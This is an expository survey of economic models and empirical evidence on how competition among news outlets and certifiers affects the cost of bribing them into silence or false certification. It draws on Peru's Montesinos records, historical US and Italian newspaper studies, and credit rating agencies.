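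Unsuspecting readers also make silence cheap in Drufuca's *Information, Media and Elections* (2014), though for a different reason. Voters in her model stay uninformed if news isn't worth its price plus the time and effort of following it. She finds that capture is widespread and costs politicians very little. As Trombetta and Rossignoli explain, her voters don't realise that an outlet might be captured, so they keep paying for it when it is. The outlet therefore loses no readers by keeping quiet and needs little compensation.

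They add that competition in Drufuca's model may allow a politician to capture only part of the market. But silence is cheap in her model mainly because readers are loyal, and it would be cheap under a monopoly too. Drufuca finds that politicians have less incentive to bribe when the bribe might be detected. If readers cancelled their subscriptions after learning of a bribe, outlets would also demand more money to take one.

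### Letting a rival do the work

The incumbent does not need to pay for silence if nobody investigates her. Rivalry can leave her uninvestigated when outlets free-ride, meaning that they wait for others to pay for an investigation and then repeat the findings.

Suppose a published scandal attracts an audience worth 3, an investigation costs 1 and it succeeds half of the time. A single newspaper expects to earn 1.5, so it investigates and makes a profit of 0.5. If there are two newspapers and the second can copy the story within minutes, each gets half of the audience whoever found it. The expected profits are as follows, assuming that both investigations would uncover the same evidence:

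| | Rival investigates | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper investigates | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Newspaper waits | 0.75 | 0 |

Each newspaper does better by waiting, whatever it expects the other to do. So neither investigates, although a single newspaper would have. This can't happen in Besley and Prat's model, because an outlet without its own evidence earns nothing from the story.

Copying also lowers the price of silence if a newspaper does obtain the evidence. Suppose an employee hands a memo to one newspaper for free. If that newspaper publishes and its rival copies the story at once, it earns 1.5 rather than 3, so the incumbent can silence it for 1.5. The incumbent doesn't have to pay the rival, which has nothing to report. With ten newspapers that all copy at once, the one with the memo would accept 0.3. The total cost of capture is the audience divided by the number of outlets,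 whereas in Besley and Prat's model it is the audience multiplied by that number.

The difference depends on who has the evidence and how quickly others can use it. In the example, a newspaper would investigate again if it could keep at least two-thirds of the audience for its scoop, perhaps because rivals need a day to confirm the story or because readers prefer the original. Employees could also make bribery harder by sending the same memo to several newspapers, since the incumbent would then have to pay each one.

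Readers may also remember who broke a story. *The market for scoops* (Andina-Díaz, García-Martínez and Parravano, 2017) models outlets that compete to publish scoops, and whose future reputation depends both on publishing them and on whether they are true. In the two-newspaper example, an investigation succeeds half the time and has an expected loss of 0.25, so the credit for each scoop would have to be worth more than 0.5 to make up for the loss. A large newspaper that depends on its reputation might value a scoop that highly, but a website that gets its readers from search results probably wouldn't.

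### When outlets can invent a scandal

Competition for readers can also tempt outlets to publish false accusations or work to defend them. Paying for silence then appeals to honest politicians too.

Trombetta and Rossignoli extend their model so that an outlet without real evidence may obtain a fabricated story, which voters can't tell from a real one. They find an equilibrium in which good and bad politicians are equally willing to pay for silence, and the total cost of capture is the same as in the original model. Voters still turn against a politician after a bad report, because such reports are more common when the politician is bad.

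A free press can be much less useful under these conditions, even though it costs as much to silence. Suppose real evidence emerges against 80 per cent of bad politicians, and a fabricated story appears in 80 per cent of cases where there is no real evidence. Without bribes, 96 per cent of bad politicians would face a scandal, but so would 80 per cent of good ones. A politician deciding whether to steal would have little reason to hold back, since she would probably be accused anyway. If more competition makes fabrication more common, the press can become less effective at deterring corruption without any outlet becoming easier to bribe.

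### Silence that nobody pays for

In January 1998 *Newsweek* decided not to run its own reporter's story about President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. The *Drudge Report*, a much less influential website, published it, and the *Washington Post* followed three days later. Mark Whitaker, then *Newsweek*'s managing editor, later said that getting the story wrong could have been "a mortal blow to Newsweek's reputation".

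*A Theory of Media Self-Silence* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2015) begins with this case. Its outlets take no bribes and want only a reputation for good sources. Some have perfect sources and others have sources that are often wrong, but readers can't tell which. Printing a scandal may set off an inquiry that shows whether the story was true. If a monopoly prints routine news instead, readers never find out what it left out.

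Suppose readers give an outlet a 50 per cent chance of having perfect sources, but its sources are right only 70 per cent of the time. If readers expect it to print everything it hears, its reputation stays at 50 per cent when it prints routine news. If it prints a scandal, its reputation rises to about 59 per cent if an inquiry confirms the story and falls to zero if the inquiry finds it false. On average, an inquiry would leave it with 41 per cent, so it prefers to hold back some of its stories. If its sources were right 95 per cent of the time, the average would still be just under 49 per cent, and it would still prefer to hold some back.

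This matters for bribery because an outlet that would rather not publish needs no bribe. Here, though, rivals raise the bribe needed to keep an outlet silent, because if another outlet reports the truth, readers will conclude that the one that missed the scandal had poor sources.

The size of this effect depends on how often readers would learn the truth if the outlet stayed silent. Suppose they learn it 90 per cent of the time if the outlet prints the scandal. If they would otherwise learn it from rivals only 10 per cent of the time, the outlet prints every scoop only if its sources are right at least 83 per cent of the time. If rivals would reveal the truth half the time, that threshold falls to 58 per cent.

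The 2015 paper concludes that competition reduces this kind of silence, although an outlet with weak sources may still hold back. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2018), in *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, separate two forms of competition. In the first, one outlet gets the scoop and others follow after it decides whether to publish. An outlet with strong sources always publishes, but one with a high reputation and weak sources may suppress every scandal. In the second, two outlets decide at the same time, and suppressing every scandal is never an equilibrium, perhaps because neither outlet controls whether the public looks into the matter.

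The journal version, *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2020), is more cautious. It concludes that sequential competition does not strongly push outlets towards accuracy, but that simultaneous competition can. A politician might therefore have more to fear from two newspapers that receive the same leak at the same time than from many that wait to see what the most respected one does.

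The 2018 version finds that readers may be better off if outlets suppress stories from weak sources when a false accusation does more harm than a missed true one. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an editor rejected such a story to protect readers or because of a bribe.

### Which way each condition pushes

The effect of adding outlets depends on which of these conditions holds in a particular market:

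| Condition | Effect of more outlets on the cost of silence |
|---|---|
| Every outlet has convincing evidence, and one report informs most voters | Raises it with each outlet |
| Most voters don't look for political news, and profit grows faster than readership | Raises it at first, then lowers it towards zero, with small rises in between |
| Most voters don't look for political news, and profit is proportional to readership | Mostly raises it, with a drop each time the politician can leave another outlet free |
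| The new outlets carry no political news | Lowers it, to nothing if there are enough of them |
| Readers doubt an accusation that other outlets don't repeat, and don't suspect bribery | Lowers it if the loss of credibility outweighs the extra bribes |
| Readers stay loyal to a captured outlet | Little effect, since each outlet's silence is cheap anyway |
| Only one outlet has the evidence, and rivals can copy its story at once | Lowers it, and discourages investigation |
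| Outlets can publish fabricated scandals | Same as without fabrication, but a free press tells voters less |
| Outlets hold back stories to protect their reputation | Raises it, more reliably when outlets decide at the same time and have strong sources |

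## What does the evidence from news media show?

Economists can rarely check these models against actual bribes, because few people who pay bribes keep records. But Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Fujimori, asked for written receipts, made television owners sign contracts and filmed his own negotiations. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used receipts, transcripts of 66 meetings, testimony and interviews to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

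### What Montesinos paid

| Recipients | Usual monthly payment | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them, but the gap is far too large for the missing figures to matter. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

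Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed them, but their channels were heavily in debt, which should have made them easier to bribe. McMillan and Zoido think the difference has more to do with how many people Montesinos needed in each group. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could turn to another if one asked for too much. On the Supreme Court, he needed three of the five judges.

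He had no such choice with television, because any widely watched channel that he left out could broadcast a scandal by itself. This is the situation in Besley and Prat's model, where the briber has to compensate every outlet for giving up the chance to break the story alone. The Peruvian figures are good evidence for this part of the theory, since they let us compare bribes that the same man paid in the same country at the same time. They can't show whether another channel would have raised the total he paid, because the number of channels hardly changed.

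The prices also differ from those in Besley and Prat's model, where the politician makes a final offer and each outlet gets only what it gives up by staying silent. Montesinos haggled, and McMillan and Zoido argue that the owners obtained a share of what control of television was worth to him. That control was worth a great deal because millions of people can learn about a scandal from a broadcast and know that everyone else has learned about it too, which makes it easier for them to protest together.

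The second difference is that Channel 4 received three times as much as Channel 2. If either channel could have won the whole audience by breaking a story, buying each one's silence should have cost about the same. The gap suggests that many viewers stayed with their usual channel, although Channel 4's owners may have bargained better. The payment to Channel 5 doesn't show which explanation is right, because McMillan and Zoido describe it as similar to Channel 2's but also list a $9 million contract for it, the same total as Channel 4's.

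In the models, an outlet that takes the money keeps its side of the deal. Montesinos could not sue an outlet that broke its deal, so he paid in monthly instalments. Under its contract, Channel 2 received $500,000 at the start of each month and gave him a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, for the same amount. He would destroy the letter once the channel had done its part, which included letting him review each day's news before it aired. He could also threaten to release his films, but doing so would incriminate him too.

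### The outlets he did not buy

Montesinos did not pay the newspapers *La República* and *El Comercio*, the magazine *Caretas*, or *El Comercio*'s cable news channel, Channel N. Most Peruvians could not afford Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of subscribers. "What do I care about El Comercio?" he asked in one recording, pointing out that it printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached 2 million people.

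This fits Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, in which a politician can leave an outlet unbribed if it informs too few voters to change the result. But Montesinos can't have considered only audience size, because he also paid $1,000 an issue to *El Chato*, a tabloid with a small circulation that came out two or three days a week. McMillan and Zoido conclude that he worried much more about ordinary Peruvians, who read the tabloids, than about the educated readers of the serious press. *El Comercio* may also have been impossible to buy. It was in good financial health, one family had controlled it since 1898, and its owners valued its reputation highly.

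The tabloids sold stories as well as silence. *El Tío* reportedly charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article. Tabloids also ran hundreds of stories attacking journalists who investigated the government, and one headline called three of them rabid animals. Besley and Prat's model does not cover such stories, because it assumes that outlets can hide news but not invent it. The stories are closer to Vaidya and Gupta's account, in which an accusation has less effect when other outlets do not support it. McMillan and Zoido report that Peruvians found it hard to judge the allegations in the independent papers, because Montesinos would deny them and make accusations of his own.

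Channel 2 had once been independent too. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had refused $19 million for a veto over its news programmes. In 1997 the channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents who had talked to the press, and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. Montesinos later paid them $500,000 a month for their silence, a rate at which $19 million would have covered more than three years.

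Gehlbach and Sonin's theory predicts that a government may turn to force when bribery is too expensive. In this case force provoked demonstrations in Lima, condemnation by Peru's bishops and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives. Montesinos did not use such force against any other channel, perhaps because of this backlash or because the others had agreed to take his money.

### How the secret came out

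Channel 9 received $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, including Luis Iberico. By 2000 Iberico was an opposition congressman. He and a colleague, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Olivera played it at a press conference in September 2000.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play down the story, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. The channels Montesinos had paid then broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

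The bribed channels behaved as Besley and Prat would expect. Once Channel N had the story, they could no longer keep it secret by staying silent, and they would have lost viewers by ignoring it. The events also show the risk of capturing only some outlets. Leaving Channel N free was safe only while its news stayed among its subscribers, and a few screens were enough to spread it further.

The type of evidence also mattered. The independent papers had accused the government of corruption for years, but the tape was the kind of verifiable evidence that Besley and Prat assume. It came from an insider rather than from competing reporters, so the case provides little evidence on whether rivalry makes journalists investigate more.

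Even good evidence doesn't always bring down a government. Also in 2000, an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents and manipulate an election. Some of the tapes included talk of getting rid of a journalist who was later found dead. Kuchma waited out the protests and stayed in power. McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak after two years of poor growth and an election so obviously rigged that it had led to street protests.

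### Rivals and scandal coverage in the United States

Studies of American newspapers don't include bribe prices, as the Peruvian records do, but they cover markets with different levels of competition, which the Peruvian records almost entirely lack. Galvis, Snyder and Song (2016), in *Newspaper Market Structure and Behavior*, compared coverage of 121 political scandals in 157 newspapers between 1870 and 1910, when many papers openly supported a party. They used keyword searches to measure how heavily each newspaper covered each scandal. Bias here means giving more space to the other party's scandals than to those of the newspaper's own party.

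Newspapers with two competitors showed less than half as much bias as those with none. For example, if a Republican paper with no competitors printed 20 more articles about a Democratic scandal than about a similar Republican one, the estimate suggests a gap of fewer than ten for a paper with two competitors. In *Discussion of Fonseca, Snyder, and Song*, a comment on an early version of the study, Petrova (2012) noted that monopoly papers substantially under-reported scandals in their own party.

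We would expect this result if a paper loses readers by leaving out news that its rivals print. It also eases Gentzkow and Shapiro's concern that competition might push papers to tell partisan readers what they want to hear. However, Trombetta and Rossignoli caution that the study can't separate political capture from other causes of bias. For example, a Republican editor might bury a Republican scandal out of loyalty rather than for money. Cities with several papers may also have had more politically mixed readers, which would give an editor another reason to be fair.

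Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2004), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, describe many nineteenth-century American newspapers as public relations tools that politicians funded. They find that the share of urban dailies calling themselves independent rose from 11 per cent in 1870 to 62 per cent in 1920, and they attribute the rise to cheaper production, which made newspapers larger and more competitive.

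But larger size and stronger competition arrived together, so the trend can't show which one freed the press. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2021) also questions the timing. It measures open support for parties in editorials and coverage of party politics, and finds that newspapers became less partisan gradually, with as much change after the 1910s as before. Many American cities lost daily newspapers in those later decades. If papers became less partisan while local rivals were closing, competition was probably only one of the causes.

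### New newspapers in Italy and France

Newspaper openings and closures allow a sharper test, because researchers can compare the same town before and after. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio made this comparison in *Meet the Press* (2014) for Italian municipalities with more than 15,000 inhabitants from 1993 to 2010. They found no sign that turnout, re-election rates or the efficiency of local government were already moving before a newspaper arrived in the direction they moved afterward. This makes it less likely that newspapers chose towns where politics was already improving.

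An additional newspaper had the following effects:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Turnout in municipal elections | Up 0.45 percentage points |
| Re-election of mayors who ran again | Up 10.76 percentage points |
| Share of revenue due that the town collected within the year | Up 2.16 percentage points |
| The same share when the mayor could run again | Up 4.66 percentage points |

The increase in re-election is large, about 14 per cent of the average rate. At first sight it contradicts Besley and Prat's basic model, in which a freer press removes more bad incumbents. A politician who controls the news should find it easier to stay in office, so Trombetta and Rossignoli cite the increase as anecdotal support for their theory that more competition can make capture easier.

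The figures on revenue make that reading less likely. A mayor who had bought the press would have less reason to run the town well, yet local government became more efficient. The improvement was greater when mayors could stand for re-election and so had more to gain from pleasing voters. Drago and colleagues conclude that newspapers made mayors work harder, and that voters then rewarded them. They found no effect on the age, education or other observable traits of the people elected. Besley and Prat's variant with theft, in which closer scrutiny makes a bad incumbent steal less, allows a similar result.

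Newspapers beyond the first one or two also brought benefits. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson found a different pattern in the United States between 1869 and 2004. As Drago and colleagues describe that study, a new newspaper raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points, but most of the effect came from the first paper in a market.

The Italian effects came mainly from local printed newspapers that already circulated in a town before they began to cover its news. Counting outlets may therefore miss the change in coverage. A newspaper that people already read can inform many of them as soon as it starts covering local government, while a new website with the same coverage may reach almost nobody. Drago and colleagues also note that Italy's national news market was much more concentrated and that political interests could capture it, so the results may not apply to national politicians.

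The evidence from France on how competition affects newspapers themselves is less encouraging. Cagé (2014), in *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*, also uses local changes in the number of newspapers. She found that established papers lost circulation and revenue after a rival entered, as the previous section described. According to Trombetta and Rossignoli, these papers' newsrooms also shrank by 16 to 53 per cent, and the share of hard news fell by 9 to 13 per cent.

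A newspaper that loses half its reporters is less likely to find a scandal. It may also accept a smaller bribe, though Cagé's figures don't measure bribes. In Besley and Prat's model, a briber has to pay only the outlets that hold the evidence. A town that gains an outlet may become less likely to have several that hold the same evidence. The French and Italian results can both be true, since a town may still learn more from two smaller newsrooms than it did from one large one. That depends on whether the second newspaper uncovers stories that the first would have missed.

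### Comparing whole countries

Besley and Prat also looked for a connection between newspaper ownership and corruption in 88 countries. They counted state ownership as high when the state held at least 30 per cent of the market among the top five newspapers, and ownership as concentrated when the top five outlets had more than 75 per cent of the newspaper market. Their corruption scale runs from 0 to 6, and one point is about the difference between the United States and Peru.

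| Newspaper market | Leader's average years in office | Average corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| Low state ownership | 5.23 | 2.41 |
| High state ownership | 12.44 | 3.66 |
| Less concentrated | 5.33 | 2.36 |
| More concentrated | 10.79 | 3.51 |

All four gaps are too large to attribute to chance, and they run in the direction the model predicts. But Besley and Prat call the evidence crude and do not claim that it shows cause and effect. Long tenure could cause concentration, since a leader who stays in power for 20 years has time to take over newspapers or drive them out of business. Poverty could cause both concentration and corruption, since a poor country may have too few readers to support many newspapers and too little money to pay honest officials. And a dictator who holds no real elections can own the newspapers and stay in power without bribing an editor.

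The comparison doesn't separate the effect of state ownership from that of competition either. A country where the state owns nearly all the newspapers will usually count as concentrated too, so the two halves of the table partly cover the same countries. Besley and Prat would expect state ownership to make capture cheaper even if the number of outlets stayed the same.

A policy change that increased competition in some countries before others would be a better test. A 2020 abstract of *The Price of Silence* in an Italian university repository describes one, Europe's switch to digital terrestrial television, which made room for more channels. Trombetta and Rossignoli claim that the switch reduced the media's freedom from political influence. This would be the most direct evidence for their view that more competition can help a government.

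The claim is hard to rely on. The abstract gives no effect size, and the manuscript of 15 December 2020 doesn't mention the test in its abstract or its outline of the paper. In that manuscript's introduction, Trombetta and Rossignoli offer anecdotal evidence instead and note that there is little precise evidence on how competition affects capture. They may have dropped the test or moved it to other work. Until they publish the details, it is better to treat their paper as a theory without a test of its own. Even a sound test would have to account for the financial crisis, which hurt media companies in the same years that many European countries made the switch.

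International comparisons can also miss the form that capture takes. *Silence the Media or the Story?* (Louis-Sidois and Mougin, 2020) distinguishes a government that influences what journalists investigate from one that lets them investigate and then pays to suppress what they find. The paper uses surveys by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, covering 169 countries from 2012 to 2018. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, made governments look more corrupt in some countries than in others, so the paper compares changes in the more exposed countries with changes in the less exposed ones.

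The results support both predictions. As people come to see a government as more corrupt, it becomes more likely to interfere with investigations. In less developed media markets, it also becomes less likely to pay to suppress finished stories, possibly because controlling the newsroom once is cheaper than buying each story when reporters would find a scandal every month. A fall in the number of suppressed stories could then mean that journalists had stopped looking, which someone counting bribes for individual stories would mistake for an improvement.

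### Paying with advertisements

Montesinos used state advertising as well as cash to bribe the media. The Peruvian state increased its spending on advertising by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999 and became the country's largest advertiser. It also let media companies pay off tax debts by carrying free advertisements for the government's health agency. Such arrangements are much easier to defend in public than cash bribes, since governments have good reasons to advertise vaccines or elections.

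Government advertising also leaves records that researchers can use. According to Trombetta and Rossignoli, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) found that Argentine newspapers with more government advertising gave corruption scandals less space. Szeidl and Szucs (2017) found that the Hungarian government captured media by placing advertising where a buyer interested only in reaching the public would not.

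Both findings are closer to capture by bribery than a measure of partisan bias is, because both involve a government giving newspapers something of value. A correlation like the Argentine one could arise because the government pays papers to drop scandals, or because it prefers to advertise in papers whose editors already support it. Neither finding shows whether an additional newspaper would have made the payments less effective.

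Beattie and colleagues' study of car recalls is the closest evidence on whether competition makes news media easier or harder to bribe, although the payer is a carmaker rather than a government. They found that American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised with them. Competition between newspapers weakened this effect, while competition for advertising, including from websites, strengthened it.

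An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A carmaker spends $200,000 a year on advertisements in a newspaper, which would lose $50,000 in sales if it buried news of the carmaker's recall. If the carmaker has no other way to reach those readers, it will probably keep advertising whatever the paper prints, so the editor risks little by running the story. Once a website reaches the same readers, the carmaker can easily move its advertisements there. Printing the story may then cost the paper $200,000, so the editor does better by burying it. If a second newspaper covers the recall, the first might lose $250,000 from angry readers by burying the story, and the editor would print it after all.

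Whether advertising makes the press freer depends partly on who the advertisers are. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite work by Hamilton and by Petrova linking the growth of the advertising market to the rise of independent American newspapers. A newspaper that sells space to hundreds of shops does not need a political party's money, and no single shop can do it much harm by leaving. Its position is much weaker if it depends on one carmaker or ministry, even if it has many rivals.

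### How close the evidence comes to bribery

Of these studies, only the Peruvian one records what a briber paid to keep a range of outlets quiet, and the number of outlets hardly changed during it. The studies that compare different numbers of outlets measure other things, such as the space given to a scandal, the share of mayors who are re-elected or the size of a newsroom. Trombetta and Rossignoli explain that it is hard to compare capture across different numbers of outlets because the number varies from town to town, while researchers often measure capture only for whole countries. They cite a 2016 review by Enikolopov and Petrova, which found that competition helps reduce media capture but that the tests for capture are generally indirect.

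Each of these indirect measures can change for reasons other than bribery. Coverage can become fairer because an editor wants to sell papers to supporters of both parties, and turnover can fall because mayors are doing a better job. Bribery can also become more expensive without changing coverage if the politician can still afford it, as with the second and third outlets in Besley and Prat's example.

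A direct test would compare payments to similar outlets in towns with different numbers of rivals. Records of such payments are scarce, and those that exist may not be typical. Peru's records became public because an insider stole a tape and one channel that had not been bribed broadcast it, so they describe a scheme that failed. If a politician pays every outlet and none reveals it, the town may appear in the data as a place without scandals.

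## What happens when evaluators compete for the business of those they judge?

When evaluators compete for clients rather than readers, a carmaker with faulty brakes can shop for a laboratory that will pass them, and may find one even if every laboratory is honest.

### How far shopping can go without a bribe

Suppose each laboratory wrongly passes a bad product with probability 0.2, and one laboratory's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Three laboratories all catch the fault with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a carmaker that needs only one pass gets it with probability 0.49. The result is very different if a single failure keeps the brakes off the road:

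| Laboratories | Chance that bad brakes get through if one pass is enough | Chance if one failure stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |

The strict rule also blocks good products. If each laboratory wrongly fails sound brakes with probability 0.2, only about half of sound brakes will get past three laboratories. The figures depend on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If all five use the same flawed test, they will all make the same mistakes, and the chance of a mistake stays at 0.2 under either rule.

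How an extra inspector affects the cost of bribery depends on how many signatures a firm needs. If three inspectors would sign a false certificate for $5,000, $20,000 and $60,000, a firm that needs one signature pays $5,000, while a firm that needs all three pays $85,000. Adding a fourth inspector raises the total if the firm needs every signature. If it needs only one, the price stays at $5,000 unless the new inspector would accept less. However, the firm has to find out who will accept the least, and an honest inspector may report the offer.

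### What a certifier loses by lying

A certifier caught lying loses its future clients, and Strausz works out when that threat is enough to keep it honest. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The producer knows the quality, but buyers learn it only by using the product, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A certifier offers to test the product and announce its true quality for a price *p*, and the test costs the certifier *c*.

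If *p* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, producers with quality above 0.5 pay for the test. The rest sell without a certificate for 0.25, the average quality of uncertified products. A producer with quality of exactly 0.5 earns 0.25 either way. In general, producers with quality above 2*p* pay for the test, so the certifier expects to earn (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period, or 0.125 in this example.

A producer with a worthless product also gets 0.25 for it without a certificate. A false certificate of top quality would let him sell it for 1, so he would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, or 1 − *p*. Only a share *k* (Strausz's λ) of the bribe's value reaches the certifier, so if *k* is 0.5, a bribe of 0.75 is worth 0.375 to it. The certifier loses all its future fees once the buyer has used the product.

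The value of those fees depends on the discount factor δ, which is what one unit of income in the next period is worth today. The certifier stays honest if its future fees are worth at least as much as the bribe:

δ(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *k*(1 − *p*)

In the example, the bribe is worth three times what the certifier expects to earn in a period, so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 3, which means δ must be at least 0.75. If several certifiers charge the same price and divide the producers equally, each has less to lose, but the bribe stays the same because a dishonest producer has to pay only one of them.

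| Certifiers sharing the market | Expected fees per period for each | Smallest δ that keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.92 |

Doubling *k* to 1 would have the same effect on a single certifier as giving it a rival. Making bribes twice as wasteful would therefore offset doubling the number of certifiers.

### Why honest certification tends to monopoly

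Strausz does not calculate an equal split, because competition in his model leaves only one certifier with any work. But he gives the same reason for this result: a certifier that shares the market expects fewer future jobs, so each job has to pay more to keep it honest.

If δ is 0.9, for example, a single certifier can stay honest at a price of about 0.06, while two that share the market must each charge about 0.13. One of the two could cut its price to 0.12 and attract every producer. Buyers would still trust it, because it would have the whole market to lose. Rivals can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 0.06, where only a certifier with all the business can stay honest. Competition therefore lowers the price, but producers end up using one certifier.

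The price may also have to be higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose. With *c* = 0, fees are highest at a price of 0.25, so a slightly higher price reduces them very little. Fewer producers then pay for a test, so better products remain among the uncertified ones and raise their average price. This leaves a dishonest producer with less to gain from a false certificate. At a price of 0.29, the largest bribe falls by about 5 per cent and the certifier's expected fees by less than 3 per cent, which lowers the required δ only from 0.75 to about 0.745.

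The advantage of concentration also explains why producers don't vouch for themselves. Suppose ten producers take turns selling, and buyers stop believing any producer who lies. A producer with a worthless product gains 1 by claiming top quality and loses an average of 0.5 on each later turn. Because his next turn is ten periods away, he stays honest only if δ is at least 0.96. A certifier that tests for all ten has more future business to lose, but can still take only one producer's bribe at a time.

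Strausz notes that real certification markets tend to be highly concentrated, as his theory predicts, but there may be other reasons for this. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, point to barriers to entry in credit rating, including a special status that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created in 1975 and long granted to very few agencies.

The thresholds are also easier to meet if certifiers have frequent work. Suppose they value income a year away at 10 per cent less than income today. If one product arrives each year, δ is 0.9, and up to three certifiers can share the market in the example and remain honest. If one arrives every day, δ is about 0.9997, and more than a thousand can. But the largest bribe in the example is only three times the price of a test. The firm with the overheating heaters would pay up to $1 million to avoid a recall,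 while an inspection might cost a few thousand dollars. Dividing the market is therefore most dangerous where contracts are rare and one client would pay far more than the price of a test to hide a defect.

Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal, may make capture worse, because auditors who earn less have less to lose. This argument works if a dishonest auditor would lose its consulting income once the public found out, but not if the audited firm gives it consulting contracts as a reward for going easy on the accounts, as Enron allegedly did with Andersen.

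### Why less detailed certificates can limit bribes

Pollrich and Wagner show in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a single certifier can also make itself harder to bribe by telling buyers less. In one of their examples, a product's quality is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two higher levels are equally likely. If the certifier announces the exact quality, a producer with a worthless product will pay up to 1 for the top certificate. If it announces only that a product has passed, buyers pay 0.75, the average quality of the products that pass, so no producer will pay a bribe of more than 0.75.

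The certifier charges 3/8 and sells the same number of certificates under both systems, so it has as much to lose by lying under either. Pollrich and Wagner put the required δ at 16/19 (about 0.84) for exact grades and 16/20 (0.80) for a simple pass. The fee and costs they state imply higher figures, about 0.88 and 0.84, but the simple pass still requires a lower δ.

This is similar to Strausz's higher price, since both narrow the gap between the best certificate and none. It does not make up for losing half the market. If two certifiers split the producers in this example equally, each would need a δ of about 0.93 with exact grades and 0.91 with a simple pass.

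A pass mark also creates a temptation to lie when products just above and just below it are almost the same. A producer who narrowly fails has a lot to gain from a very small lie, and buyers may never notice it. The example avoids this problem because a product that fails is worth nothing. Coarse grades are probably a better safeguard where buyers eventually discover that a product is bad, as they do when a heater overheats.

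### If buyers are slow to notice or reluctant to leave

Strausz assumes that buyers discover every false certificate. If they discovered only half, a certifier would risk only half of its future income by lying, and a single certifier would need a δ of 0.86 instead of 0.75 to stay honest. If they discovered one in ten, a single certifier would need 0.97, and four certifiers sharing the market would each need 0.99. A δ of 0.95 would then be too low to keep even a single certifier honest, so reducing the number of certifiers would not help.

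Delay has a similar effect. If a lie always comes out, but only after five periods, a single certifier needs a δ of about 0.85 to resist one bribe. The δ it needs in practice is higher, because a certifier that has lied once and expects to be exposed has little reason to refuse more bribes in the meantime.

Honest mistakes also make lies harder to punish. If buyers abandon a certifier after every error, even an honest one will eventually lose its business. If they forgive errors, a dishonest one can claim that it made a mistake.

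*The Credibility of Certifiers* (Stolper, 2011) describes Andersen's collapse as rare, since certifiers that are caught usually pay a fine or lose only some of their business. It also shows that a certifier may issue false certificates even when buyers know that it does. Suppose 100 producers have good products, an honest certificate adds $10 to a product's price, and each false certificate costs the certifier $8 in expected penalties. If buyers believed every certificate, the certifier could sell false ones for $10 and gain $2 on each.

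Buyers expect this, so they pay less for certified products. In equilibrium, the certifier issues 25 false certificates along with the 100 true ones, and each of the 125 is worth $8. Its revenue is $1,000, the same as if it had issued only the true ones and buyers had believed it, but it also pays $200 in penalties. It would be better off if it could make a binding promise to be honest. Without one, it gains by issuing another false certificate whenever buyers trust it too much. This certifier has no rivals, so monopoly does not guarantee honesty. Raising the expected penalty to $10 would end the false certificates.

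The case for a single certifier also depends on whether buyers would stop using it. They may have no alternative if regulators require its certificate. Bolton and colleagues point out that customers of a dishonest rating agency can switch if there are two agencies, but not if there is only one.

In Strausz's example, a monopolist that would lose only a third of its future business by lying needs a δ of 0.90 to stay honest, compared with 0.86 for each of two certifiers that would lose everything. A monopolist is easier to keep honest than one of two rivals only if it would lose more than half of its business by lying, or more than a quarter when compared with one of four. But rivals don't always benefit from each other's disgrace. If one auditor's fraud makes investors distrust all auditors, its clients, like a monopolist's, may have nowhere better to go.

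### When investors don't notice a missing rating

Certifiers in Strausz's model take secret bribes. Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will default, have faced a similar temptation from openly agreed fees. According to an SEC report quoted by Bolton and colleagues, an agency typically received its fee only if its rating was issued. A borrower could see a proposed rating and refuse to buy it, so an agency that proposed an unfavorable one risked losing the fee.

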